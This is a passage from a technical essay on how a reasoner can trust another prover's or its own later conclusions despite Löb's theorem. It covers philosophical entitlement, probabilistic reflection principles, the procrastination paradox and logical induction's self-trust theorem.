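The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that a belief can be in good standing either because the believer has reasons for it, which he calls justification, or without such reasons, which he calls entitlement. If a stranger tells you the way to the station, you normally believe it without first arguing that strangers are mostly honest. Burge's Acceptance Principle states that a person may accept something that is presented to them as true and that they understand, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

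Elizabeth Fricker called the principle a "charter for gullibility", and argued that adults should and do draw on what they know about people. Burge replied that small children learn from others long before they could argue from such knowledge. On either view, the mathematician and M may believe that a proof exists, because the mathematician knows that her colleague is competent and M has even verified the prover's program.

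But the colleague said "PA proves A", and accepting this gives her only Prov(A). Nobody has presented A itself as true, so the Acceptance Principle doesn't apply to A.

It would be different if he had said "A". If he has read the proof, he believes A because he followed the argument, without needing any opinion about PA's soundness. She can then accept A on his word, and neither of them has used the soundness schema. Mathematicians probably learn many of their theorems this way, which may be why Löb's theorem doesn't trouble them in practice.

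This doesn't work if nobody has followed a proof of the sentence. The colleague can show that PA proves G, the sentence whose shortest proof is too long to fit in the observable universe, but he can't read that proof. He can assert G only if he has already moved from Prov(G) to G. The thesis advisers are in a worse position, because on Burge's account testimony passes on a warrant that someone else had, and in the endless chain nobody had one. Each adviser may be entitled to believe the theorem at first, but learning how the chain works would be a strong reason to stop believing it.

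Burge also applied the view to computers. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem with a computer that checked far more cases than people could. Burge argued in 1998 that a computer can count as a source of reason because people programmed it, and that such a proof can give knowledge independent of experience. He later withdrew the claim that testimony can give such knowledge, and described the warrant for computer proofs as partly inductive. Both positions support the step from the display to Prov(A), which M could already take.

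### From relying on PA to believing it sound

Crispin Wright uses "entitlement" for the things we have to take for granted in an inquiry. When I check the time on my watch, I take for granted that someone set it correctly. Wright holds that we may trust such a presupposition without evidence if we have no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on presuppositions no more secure. This gives us a right to trust the presupposition, but not to believe it.

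Horsten argues that reflection can turn this trust into belief. In one of his examples, Daphne trusts the nurse who looks after her mother but has never asked herself whether the nurse treats her mother well. Once she notices her trust, she can reasonably either believe that her mother is well treated or trust the nurse less, but she can't keep her full trust without the belief.

A mathematician who has never considered whether PA is consistent can go through a similar process:

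1. She notices that she is disposed to accept each axiom of PA and each step of a proof, and concludes by induction that she is disposed to accept whatever PA proves.
2. She asks what would happen if she derived a contradiction in PA, and realises that her commitment to PA would collapse. She can now accept PA more cautiously, for example as a useful tool until something goes wrong. If she keeps her full commitment, she has to believe that PA is consistent.
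3. She codes proofs as numbers and verifies that the code is correct. Her belief then becomes the arithmetical sentence Con(PA).

The inductions in the first and third stages use concepts that PA lacks, but they do not prove any new arithmetical sentences, so she hasn't implicitly assumed a theory that proves Con(PA). She adopts the new belief in the second stage, without deriving it from anything.

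Horsten thinks the process also works for the local schema. The mathematician asks herself, "Might I be able to prove A in PA even though A is false?" She cannot rationally answer yes and still accept PA without reservation. But to understand the question, she needs at least a rudimentary concept of truth. The uniform schema requires a more developed concept, and the single statement that all of PA's theorems are true requires a truth predicate.

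The local schema is enough for the mathematician to accept A from a single report. Burge's entitlement lets her accept Prov(A) on her colleague's word, and Horsten's lets her move from Prov(A) to A. But adding the schema to PA is not enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. If PA proves φ, it already proves the instance "if Prov(φ), then φ". If PA does not prove φ, the instance follows from the true universal sentence "no number codes a proof of φ". So PA plus all true universal sentences proves everything that PA plus the local schema proves, and it still does not prove Goodstein's theorem.

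Horsten weakens Feferman's thesis in two ways. He prefers "can rationally come to believe" to "ought to accept", since nobody has to go through the process. He also thinks "on the same fundamental grounds" is an overstatement, because the process uses a thought experiment and induction in a larger language. A set theorist who goes through the process for ZFC may well decide to trust ZFC a little less.

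The entitlement also depends on having good reasons for the theory. Someone who believes everything a guru teaches can notice this trust and come to believe that the guru is reliable, but isn't entitled to that belief. Someone who accepts PA⁺, which has the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, lacks the entitlement for another reason. PA⁺ proves its own inconsistency, so they would have a reason to doubt its consistency, and Wright's first condition would not hold. Adding Con(PA⁺) anyway would produce a contradiction.

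The second stage shows that fully trusting PA conflicts with doubting its soundness, but it doesn't show which of the two to give up. Whatever justified accepting PA in the first place makes believing in its soundness the better choice.

### Is there an obstacle at all?

In 2021 Morgan Rogers argued in a forum post, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, that the difficulty rests on a misunderstanding. A logic consists of symbols and rules. Whether its conclusions are true depends on what the symbols refer to, which the rules alone can't settle. For example, a chess program that lacks the castling rule may reason perfectly and still be wrong about the game. Any agent that acts on its own reasoning must already believe that the reasoning is sound, although it can't prove this. Rogers concludes that this belief also covers proofs in the same logic from any other source, so the obstacle disappears.

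One commenter replied that this only gives the agent a new system, L′, which consists of its old logic L and the belief that L is sound. The agent can now trust others who use L, but not those who use L′, which it now uses itself. Rogers answered that the belief was not meant to be an axiom. The commenter then asked how the agent would use it. If the belief plays no part in the agent's reasoning, the agent behaves exactly like the one in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, and their proofs still apply to it.

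Rogers eventually suggested that both agents could use L′ but accept each other's proofs only when they are in L. This works for M if the prover produces only PA proofs. It helps less with a long line of successors, which would run into the same limit as the ranked theories.

Relying on a process is different from believing it is sound. A chess program relies on the rules it contains but has no belief about whether they are correct. M relies on PA whenever it writes down the next line of a proof. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, but it limits what M can prove about PA, and M needs a result about PA to reason from Prov(A) to A.

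Rogers is right that people rely on their own reasoning all the time without first proving it sound. Designers can also extend what M relies on, for example by giving it the reflection rule. But the rule doesn't let M commit itself in advance about the unsettled lemma B. To do that, M needs a belief about the prover that it can use as a premise.

Rogers also proposed that an agent should be less than fully certain of soundness and test that belief against experience, which is closer to the probabilistic approaches.

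### A colleague who has taken the same step

Suppose the mathematician has reflected on PA and now accepts its soundness schema. Her theory is now T(1), which is stronger than PA. Her colleague has done the same and tells her that T(1) proves C. The schema she added covers only proofs from PA's axioms, so she can't use it to conclude C.

She can reflect again, notice that she trusts T(1), and move to T(2), as in the progressions of ranked theories. This justifies C. But if her colleague also moves to T(2), his next report may come from that theory. She can accept each report when it arrives, but she needs a stronger theory each time, and none of these theories justifies trusting everyone who uses it.

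Gödel argued in 1951 that nobody can consistently set up a definite system of axioms, see that all of them are correct, and believe that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, and their consistency doesn't follow from the axioms. This limits a mathematician who tries to adopt at once everything that reflection could ever justify. If some program lists all of it, she cannot both recognise the program and accept that its whole output is true.

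The mathematician may never face this problem, because she probably doesn't know of any such program. Horsten mentions Timothy Carlson's result that it is consistent to suppose that one is a machine without knowing which one. When she trusts her colleague, she doesn't first identify a formal theory that contains everything either of them would accept. M has identified such a theory, because it knows its own axioms and has checked that the prover uses the same ones.

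## Probabilities assigned to statements about those same probabilities

Until now M has either asserted A or not asserted it. Löb's theorem is about proof, so a reasoner that works with probabilities might avoid it. Such a reasoner would only have to let a peer's probabilities guide its own, rather than declare the peer's theory sound.

### Deferring to someone else's probabilities

Suppose the display now reads "A: 0.9", meaning that the prover gives A probability 0.9. M defers to the prover about A if, on learning this, it also gives A probability 0.9. In general, a reasoner with probabilities P defers to an expert with probabilities E if, for every φ and r,

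P(φ | E(φ) = r) = r,

where P(φ | ψ) is the probability of φ given ψ.

The expert can also be your future self. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person defers to their own future opinion, which is close to trusting a successor. For example, if you think you are equally likely to give rain a probability of 0.9 or 0.3 tomorrow, you should give it 0.6 today.

Van Fraassen argued that anyone who breaks this rule is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person would accept but that together are certain to lose money. But the rule has odd consequences, several of which Briggs (2009) discusses in *Distorted Reflection*. In an example from David Christensen, you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% sure you can fly by flapping your arms. The rule tells you to be 99% sure already. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti but expect to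 forget this, and later you will give it a probability of 10% because you have spaghetti one evening in ten. The rule tells you to lower your probability to 10% now, which is clearly wrong when you are looking at the plate.

Briggs restricts the rule to people who are certain that they will update correctly and that their evidence will be true. Everyone else should lower the later probability by the amount they expect it to be too high. Suppose you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess, and either way he will convince you completely that his answer is right. On learning that you will become certain of heads, you should raise your probability only to 0.95, because there is a 10% chance that he is guessing and half of his guesses are wrong. M could treat a prover with a known error rate in the same way.

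Briggs answers the Dutch book argument by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. A person who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because no possible situation makes both beliefs true. A person who believes that they hold two contradictory beliefs is self-doubting, and may be right. An incoherent person can be sold bets that lose them money in every possible situation, whereas the bets used against a self-doubting person lose them money only in situations where they have the probabilities they actually have. Someone who breaks van Fraassen's rule suspects that they will update badly later, which may be sensible. PA⁺, which is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, is self-doubting in a similar way.

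### A sentence that defeats exact deference

Now suppose that there are no drugs, lapses of memory or faulty provers, and that a perfectly rational reasoner defers only to its own present probabilities. Exact deference still fails. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a contradiction from a much weaker principle:

P(φ and P(φ) = 0) = 0.

Here P(φ) is the rational probability of φ. Under the principle, the statement "φ is true, but P(φ) = 0", which sounds as odd as "it is raining, but I don't believe it", must have probability 0. The principle follows from applying deference to the case P(φ) = 0.

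Let Z be a sentence equivalent to "P(Z) = 0". Then:

- By the principle, P(Z and P(Z) = 0) = 0.
- Since "P(Z) = 0" is equivalent to Z, P(Z and Z) = 0. So P(Z) = 0.
- This is what Z states, so we have proved Z.
- A rational reasoner gives a sentence it has proved a probability above 0. So P(Z) is not 0, which is a contradiction.

This argument uses neither the law of excluded middle nor proof by contradiction, which people often blame for the liar paradox. Schechter considers five responses and finds a problem with each. We could give up even this weak principle, or deny that Z has a rational probability. We could also rank the probability functions and let each deal only with sentences about lower-ranked ones, but then, as with the ranked theories, two reasoners of the same rank could not form useful opinions about each other. Rejecting the equivalence of "Z and Z" with Z seems desperate.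 Accepting the contradiction doesn't work, because a similar argument shows that every sentence has probability 1.

Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* gives some sentences only a range of probabilities, such as 0 to 1. The next system gives every sentence a single probability, but the reasoner's information about its own probabilities is slightly inexact.

### A language with a symbol for its own probabilities

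Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described this system in a 2013 draft called *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. According to an excerpt in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, the main idea is that a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function, even though it cannot contain its own truth predicate. Yudkowsky recounts in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop. The four of them spent the week proving that one version after another failed, and a day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found one that seemed to work.

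Let T be a consistent theory, such as PA or ZFC. A complete theory contains either φ or not-φ for every sentence φ. T neither proves nor refutes many sentences, so many complete consistent theories include T. Given a probability distribution over these theories, P(φ) is the total probability of those that contain φ. Probabilities defined this way are coherent. They give every theorem of T probability 1 and every sentence that T refutes 0.

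*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains how to get from the probabilities back to the theories. The procedure goes through all sentences in some order and skips any that earlier choices already settle. For each remaining sentence φ, it adds φ with the probability that P gives it conditional on the earlier choices, and otherwise adds not-φ. The result is a random complete theory that contains each sentence φ with probability exactly P(φ).

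We next add a symbol for P to the language. P(φ) is the actual probability of φ, while P('φ'), with quotation marks, is an expression in the language. The two don't have to agree yet, since a coherent P could assign probability 1 to both φ and the sentence "P('φ') = 0".

P cannot always give the sentence "a < P('φ') < b" probability 1 exactly when a < P(φ) < b, though we might want it to. To see why, let V be a sentence equivalent to "P('V') < 1". If P(V) is below 1, then "P('V') < 1" must have probability 1, and so must V, which is a contradiction. If P(V) is 1, then "P('V') < 1" must have probability below 1, and so must V, which is also a contradiction.

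Christiano and his colleagues therefore keep only one direction. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Under the system's reflection principle, if P(φ) is 0.62, then P assigns probability 1 to "P('φ') is between 0.61 and 0.63", and likewise for any narrower interval around 0.62. P need not assign probability 1 to "P('φ') is exactly 0.62".

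The principle also deals with Schechter's sentence. Suppose Z is equivalent to "P('Z') = 0". If P(Z) were above 0, "P('Z') > 0" would have probability 1, and Z would have probability 0. So P(Z) is 0. We have shown this from outside T, but T itself does not prove "P('Z') = 0". Schechter's argument therefore fails where it treats Z as something the reasoner has proved.

### "My probability is below 0.3"

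Yudkowsky gives the example of a sentence that tells its reader, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." In the system, this is a sentence Y equivalent to "P('Y') < 0.3". The table shows what the reflection principle implies for different values of P(Y):

| Suppose P(Y) is | Then P gives probability 1 to | So P(Y) must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | P('Y') is below 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | P('Y') is above 0.3 | 0 |
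| 0.3 | P('Y') is within any given distance of 0.3 | anything from 0 to 1 |

Any value below 0.3 fails for the same reason as 0.2, and any value above 0.3 fails for the same reason as 0.4, so P(Y) is exactly 0.3.

Setting P('Y') to 0.3 causes no contradiction, because every open interval around 0.3 contains numbers both below and above 0.3. P gives probability 1 to "P('Y') is between 0.2999 and 0.3001", probability 0.3 to "P('Y') is below 0.3", and probability 0.7 to "P('Y') is 0.3 or more". If the principle held for the exact value, "P('Y') = 0.3" would have probability 1, which would give Y probability 0 instead of 0.3.

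### Why such probabilities exist

For Y, we looked for a value that the principle still allows once we have supposed it, and 0.3 was the only one. The existence proof does the same for all sentences at once:

- Take any coherent probabilities P₁, and list every sentence "a < P('φ') < b" for which P₁(φ) lies between a and b.
- Let f(P₁) be the set of all coherent probabilities that give every sentence on the list probability 1. This set is not empty, because we can take any structure in which T holds and let the new symbol stand for P₁. T's axioms do not mention the symbol, so they remain true.
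- If two assignments belong to f(P₁), so does any weighted average of them.
- Suppose that a series of assignments approaches P₁, and that we pick a member of f for each one. If these members also approach a limit, the limit belongs to f(P₁). This is where the intervals have to be open. If P₁(φ) lies inside an open interval, all assignments close enough to P₁ give φ a value inside it too, whereas a value at the end of a closed interval can leave it after the smallest change.
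- Under these conditions, a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that some P belongs to f(P). This P obeys the reflection principle.

The theorem shows that P exists, but no program could approximate P as closely as desired. Such a program could go through all the sentences and each time add φ or not-φ, whichever it first found to have positive probability together with its earlier choices. This would produce a complete, consistent theory that includes PA and that a computer can list. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no such theory exists. Yudkowsky warned in his announcement that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and had shown how a self-modifying agent could use it. Logical induction, which came later, is computable and gives an approximate kind of self-trust.

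### May M now conclude A?

If M had the probabilities P, it wouldn't need the display, because P(A) is already 1 whenever A has a proof in T. But a real machine can't compute P, and the existence theorem guarantees nothing about machines that only approximate it.

The system also doesn't guarantee that Prov(B) implies B for the unsettled lemma B. If T does not prove B, then by Löb's theorem it does not prove "if Prov(B), then B". So some complete consistent extensions of T contain both Prov(B) and not-B, and P may assign them positive probability. The reflection principle doesn't prevent this, because it concerns probabilities, not proofs.

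The system does better if we replace proof with high probability. Consider all sentences of the form

if P('φ') ≥ 0.99, then φ.

P gives a probability of at least 0.99 to every sentence of the form "if P('φ') ≥ 0.99, then φ", which resembles the soundness schema. If P(φ) is at least 0.99, the conditional is at least as probable as φ. If P(φ) is below 0.99, P gives probability 1 to "P('φ') < 0.99", so the conditional has probability 1. Two reasoners with the same P can therefore accept each other's confident opinions with a small risk of error, without either needing to be stronger than the other.

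But this trust is fairly weak. When P(φ) is below 0.99, the conditional is probable only because its first part has probability 0. M would also already have every probability such a peer could report.

Exact deference still fails for sentences like Y, because Y has probability 1 given that P('Y') is below 0.3. For an ordinary interval from a to b, this problem arises only when P(φ) is exactly a or b. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the information that P('φ') does too has probability 1, so it changes nothing. If P(φ) is below a or above b, that information has probability 0.

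Using these probabilities to choose actions also causes problems. A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement described an agent choosing between two options. The first pays 10 unless a sentence like Y, but with 0.1 in place of 0.3, is true. The second always pays 5. The sentence has probability 0.1, so the first option is worth 9 on average. But the reflection principle allows a P that assigns probability 0 to the agent choosing the first option, and then places almost no restriction on what the agent expects if it makes that choice. The agent can therefore expect less than 5 from the first option and take the second. Someone who replied reported similar problems and concluded that the principle was too weak for this kind of decision-making.

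### What happens to Löb's theorem

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong tried replacing "φ has a proof" with "φ has at least a certain probability" in the proof of Löb's theorem. He found that the proof fails because D3 holds only with a slightly lower probability bound. If the reasoner's probability for φ is at least 0.91, the reasoner can be nearly certain that it is at least 0.90, but not that it is at least 0.91.

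Suppose the reasoner has proved "if my probability for φ is at least 0.8, then φ". Let L now be equivalent to "if my probability for L is at least 0.90, then φ". Following the earlier proof, the reasoner can argue:

- Suppose that my probability for L is at least 0.91. Then I am nearly certain that it is at least 0.90.
- L and "my probability for L is at least 0.90" together imply φ. So my probability for φ is at least 0.91, minus a tiny amount.
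- This is more than 0.8, so φ is true.

The reasoner has now proved φ on the assumption that its probability for L is at least 0.91. To prove L, it would have to prove φ on the weaker assumption that this probability is at least 0.90. It can replace 0.91 with a number closer to 0.90, such as 0.9001, but not with 0.90 itself.

This doesn't yet rule out some other proof of a probabilistic Löb's theorem, but Armstrong also gave a counterexample. He assumed the reasoner can prove that every sentence it proves has a probability as close to 1 as one likes, and that the probabilities of φ and not-φ add up to 1. The reasoner can refute 0 = 1, so it can prove that its probability for 0 = 1 is below 0.5. It can then prove "if my probability for 0 = 1 is at least 0.5, then 0 = 1", because the first part is false. If Löb's theorem carried over, the reasoner would also prove 0 = 1, which it doesn't.

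PA cannot prove the corresponding sentence about proofs, which amounts to Con(PA), so this is an improvement. For M the improvement is modest, though, because the counterexample uses a sentence the reasoner has already refuted.

Henkin's question also no longer has a simple answer. For a sentence equivalent to "my probability for this sentence is at least 0.5", the reasoning used for Y rules out every probability except 0, 0.5 and 1, but does not determine which of the three it is. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of a 2014 attempt to settle such sentences with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

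### The reasoner cannot believe its own reflection principle

P obeys the reflection principle for every sentence, but this is a fact about P viewed from outside. If the reasoner can give a nonzero probability to the general statement that its own probabilities obey the principle, it might suppose that the statement is true and use it to trust its successors.

Let I be the statement "my probabilities are coherent and obey the reflection principle for every sentence". A coherent P that obeys the principle can give probability 1 to its own coherence, but it must give I probability 0. Some coherent P that doesn't obey the principle gives I probability 1.

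To see why, let H be equivalent to "if I, then my probability for H is below 1":

- Suppose that I is true and that my probability for H is below 1. By I, I give probability 1 to "my probability for H is below 1". That sentence implies H, so my probability for H is 1, which is a contradiction. So if I is true, my probability for H is 1.
- If I is true, H is therefore false. If I is false, H is true. So P(H) = 1 − P(I).
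- Suppose P(I) is above 0. Then P(H) is below 1, and by the reflection principle P gives probability 1 to "my probability for H is below 1".
- But by the first step, I implies that my probability for H is 1. So P(I) is 0, which is a contradiction.

The proof assumes that coherence, as defined in I, includes giving probability 1 to the theorems of T, and that I covers sentences about probabilities, such as H. A weaker statement about one's own probabilities might still be possible. But the result rules out the simplest plan, in which a reasoner starts with a small probability that it is reliable and raises it as evidence comes in, because no evidence can raise a probability of 0.

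Fallenstein found a further limit, which *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* explains with the sentence V, equivalent to "P('V') < 1". As we saw, P(V) cannot be below 1, so it is 1. Then P gives probability 1 to "P('V') < 1", and also to "P('V') > 0.9", "P('V') > 0.99" and so on. If the weights on theories obey the usual rule for infinite sums, all these sentences are true together with probability 1. But no ordinary number is below 1 and also above 0.9, 0.99 and every later number in that sequence.

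So all of P's weight lies on theories in which the symbol P does not stand for any actual assignment of probabilities. These theories can still be right about every sentence of arithmetic that does not contain the symbol. Dropping the usual rule for infinite sums avoids this result, but then the weights obey only the rule for finite sums.

### Probably someone will press the button later

According to Fallenstein and Soares, the 2013 system has the same problem, in almost the same form, as the program whose goal is to get a button pressed, no matter when. They attribute this result to Fallenstein's technical report *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) also mentions.

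Here is one way to see it. Suppose there is an endless line of programs that can all consult P. Let E(n) be the sentence "some program after program n presses the button". Program n waits if P(E(n)) is at least 0.99, and otherwise it presses. This sounds cautious, but every program waits:

- Suppose P(E(n)) is below 0.99 for some n.
- E(n+1) implies E(n), so P(E(n+1)) is below 0.99 too.
- By the reflection principle, P gives probability 1 to "P('E(n+1)') < 0.99", and so to "program n+1 presses the button".
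- But then P(E(n)) is 1, which is a contradiction.

So P(E(n)) is at least 0.99 for every n. All the programs wait, and none of them ever presses the button. Requiring complete certainty before waiting doesn't help, because the same argument with 1 in place of 0.99 shows that P(E(n)) is 1 for every n.

P can be this wrong because it assigns probability to strange theories. If P(E(n)) is above 0.99 for every n, "program n presses the button" has probability 0 for each ordinary n. In the theories that contain E(n), the press must then occur at one of the extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers.

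As before, this requires an endless sequence of programs with no penalty for waiting. The same thing can happen with reflective oracles, which programs can query about the probable outputs of other programs that use the same oracle. In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent must press the button if the probability of a later press is below 1, and otherwise may press or not. These rules force the probability of an eventual press to be 1, but they don't force any agent to press.

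Fallenstein suggested considering only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference, hoping to prove that agents with such goals choose well. For example, if the value of a press halves with each step, pressing now is worth more than pressing later, so the first program presses even if it is certain that a later one would.

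## Logical induction: trusting a reasoner's later beliefs

No program can approximate the 2013 system's probabilities to arbitrary precision. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to the sentences of a theory and keeps revising them. Its probabilities on any one day can be badly wrong, but over time it comes to trust its own later beliefs, in a form that sentences like Z and Y do not undermine.

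### Probabilities as prices

Suppose you know how to calculate the digits of π but haven't worked out the 87,653rd. You might reasonably assign a probability of 0.1 to that digit being a 7. Your uncertainty is purely logical, because you have all the information you need but haven't finished reasoning. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty, because a coherent reasoner gives every theorem probability 1 from the start.

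Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. On day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ. A share of φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at its own prices. A slow proof search looks for theorems of the theory, which we can take to be PA. By day n, it might have found every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols.

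A trader is a program that decides how many shares to buy or sell each day. Its running time on day n may be at most polynomial in n, and its orders must change continuously with the prices. We value its shares under every assignment of true or false to sentences that fits what the search has proved so far and the rules for logical words such as "not", "and" and "or". A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit over time but never falls below some fixed amount.

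For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Its possible losses stop growing once the search finds a proof, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost five dollars. Once the search proves "φ or ψ", they are worth at least ten dollars together, even if PA never proves or disproves either sentence.

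A reasoner is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no trader exploits the market. This criterion is weaker than the usual ban on Dutch books, which lets the bookmaker use any logical fact, so that only a reasoner that knew every theorem would be safe.

Under the criterion, the price of each sentence φ approaches a limit, P∞(φ). If the price kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Similar arguments show that the limits are coherent.

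### How the algorithm sets its prices

The traders' orders depend on the day's prices, so the reasoner has to take the orders into account when it sets those prices. Suppose that at price p one trader buys 2 × (0.8 − p) shares of φ and another buys 0.2 − p, where a negative number means selling. Together they buy 1.8 − 3p shares. At a price of 0.6, the first trader buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4, so the reasoner neither gains nor loses, whether φ is true or false.

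The same approach works for any number of sentences. A rule can raise each price by the number of shares the traders would buy and lower it by the number they would sell, stopping at 0 and 1. Because the orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the traders together buy only shares that cost a dollar and sell only shares that cost nothing, so they can't gain.

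The full algorithm has to deal with infinitely many traders. On day n it does the following:

- It takes the first n traders from a list that includes every efficient one.
- For each trader and each budget of b dollars, it makes a copy with smaller orders where necessary, so that the copy can never lose more than b dollars.
- It combines the copies into one large trader, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^−(k+b). With these weights, the large trader can lose at most two dollars.
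- It searches for prices at which the large trader gains at most 2^−n dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that the search succeeds.

The large trader gains less than a dollar over all days. If any efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too. That copy's weighted gains would eventually exceed any amount the other copies could lose, and the large trader would gain without limit. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

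### The self-trust theorem

A logical inductor's probability for a sentence φ comes to match the probability it expects, on average, to assign φ later. If it expected that probability to rise, a trader could profit by buying shares in φ now and selling them later.

This match does not guarantee that a reasoner trusts its later beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that gives φ a probability of 0.5 and is certain that it will later find out the truth and believe the opposite. The average of its expected later probabilities is 0.5, which matches its current probability, but the reasoner clearly has no confidence in those later probabilities.

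Trust would mean something like this:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

This condition resembles the soundness schema, with "I will be confident of φ" in place of "φ has a proof". But it fails for some sentences about the reasoner's own probabilities, so the theorem uses a gradual threshold. For a small positive number δ, let Ind_δ(x > p) be 0 if x ≤ p, 1 if x ≥ p + δ, and (x − p)/δ in between.

Call a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on efficient if a program can write out φₙ in time polynomial in n. For each day n, let m be a later day, chosen by a rule that is not too hard to compute. Then for every efficient sequence:

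Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Ind_δ(Pₘ(φₙ) > p)) ≳ p · Eₙ(Ind_δ(Pₘ(φₙ) > p)).

Here Eₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The sign ≳ means that the left side may be smaller than the right only by an amount that shrinks to 0 as n grows. Both p and δ may vary with n.

In words, the reasoner considers the cases in which it will later give φₙ a probability above p, with less weight on those where that probability is less than δ above p. It expects φₙ to be true in cases that carry at least a fraction p of the total weight. Let p be 0.9 and δ be 0.02. Suppose the reasoner thinks there is a 20% chance that its later probability will be 0.95, a 40% chance that it will be 0.91, and a 40% chance that it will be 0.3. These cases have weights 1, 0.5 and 0, so the expected weight is 0.4. The expected weight on cases where φₙ is true must then be at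 least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, apart from the shrinking error.

The reason is again that a trader could otherwise profit. Roughly, if today's prices made the left side too small, a trader could cheaply buy a bundle that pays the weight in dollars if φₙ is true. On day m the weight is known, so the trader could sell that many shares of φₙ, at a price above p whenever the weight is above 0.

### "Tomorrow my probability for this will be below 0.5"

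Let Xₙ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "Pₙ₊₁(Xₙ) < 0.5", where Pₙ₊₁(Xₙ) is tomorrow's price for Xₙ. If that price were clearly below 0.5, Xₙ would be true and traders would buy it; if it were clearly above 0.5, Xₙ would be false and they would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such sentences approach 0.5, so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether tomorrow's price will be just below 0.5. Today's probability for Xₙ therefore approaches 0.5 too.

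Suppose the reasoner now learns something about tomorrow's probability:

| What it learns about tomorrow's probability for Xₙ | Its probability for Xₙ given this |
|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.5 | About 0 |
| It is at least 0.5 | About 0 |
| It is extremely close to 0.5 | About 0.5 |

In the first two cases the reasoner can work out that Xₙ is false. In the last case it can't tell which side of 0.5 the probability will fall on.

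This is why a sharp threshold fails. If the condition is "tomorrow's probability is at least 0.5", trust requires the probability that Xₙ is true and the condition holds to be at least half the probability that the condition holds. The condition has probability about 0.5, so the conjunction would need probability at least about 0.25. But its probability is about 0, because PA refutes it.

Now suppose the threshold is gradual, with p = 0.49 and δ = 0.01. Tomorrow's probability is equally likely to be 0.4999, which makes Xₙ true, or 0.5001, which makes it false. These values get weights of 0.99 and 1, so the expected weight is 0.995. The case where Xₙ is true contributes 0.495, more than the required 0.49 × 0.995 ≈ 0.488. The continuity of the traders' orders, like the open intervals in the 2013 reflection principle, keeps the reasoner from reacting to the exact value of its own probability.

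### A report every day

Suppose M is a logical inductor over PA and its prover displays a new theorem, Aₙ, on each day n. If the sequence of theorems is efficiently computable, M's probability for Aₙ on day n approaches 1, even if the proofs are so long that the search won't reach them until much later. Otherwise a trader could keep buying shares of Aₙ for less than their guaranteed value. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

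This partly solves Weaver's paradox, in which M knows how its check of the proof will turn out but has to carry it out anyway. A logical inductor that expects to be nearly certain of Aₙ after checking becomes nearly certain beforehand. It can also come to believe sentences like G, whose proofs nobody could write down. Let Gₙ be like G but with a limit of f(n) symbols, where f is a computable function that grows as fast as we like. Every Gₙ is a theorem, and it is easy to write out because it contains a program for f instead of the number f(n). So M's probability for Gₙ approaches 1.

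The same reasoning gives M confidence in PA's consistency up to any computable limit. For every computable function f,

Pₙ(0 = 1 has no PA proof with at most f(n) symbols) approaches 1.

As we saw, PA proves each of these sentences, but the proofs must get longer almost in proportion to the limit. M comes to believe the sentences without first finding their proofs.

To use a report, M needs bounded soundness as well as bounded consistency. Take any efficient sequence of sentences Bₙ, true or false, and consider

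if Bₙ has a PA proof with at most f(n) symbols, then Bₙ.

PA proves every sentence of this form too, so M's probabilities for these conditionals, and for the corresponding ones about "not Bₙ", approach 1. M can therefore be nearly certain in advance that whichever answer the prover displays will be right, as long as there is a computable limit on the length of the proof. Löb's theorem rules out proving both conditionals without a limit. M has such a limit if the display includes the proof's length, and could also compute one from the prover's speed and running time if it knows them.

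The first of two complications is that a conditional can be nearly certain just because its first part is unlikely. Suppose M gives "the prover has a short enough proof of Bₙ" a probability of 0.1, and "it has one, but Bₙ is false" a probability of 0.001. Once M learns that the prover has such a proof, the probability that Bₙ is false is 0.01. But if M had given the first statement a probability of only 0.002, and the second still 0.001, the probability that Bₙ is false would be 0.5.

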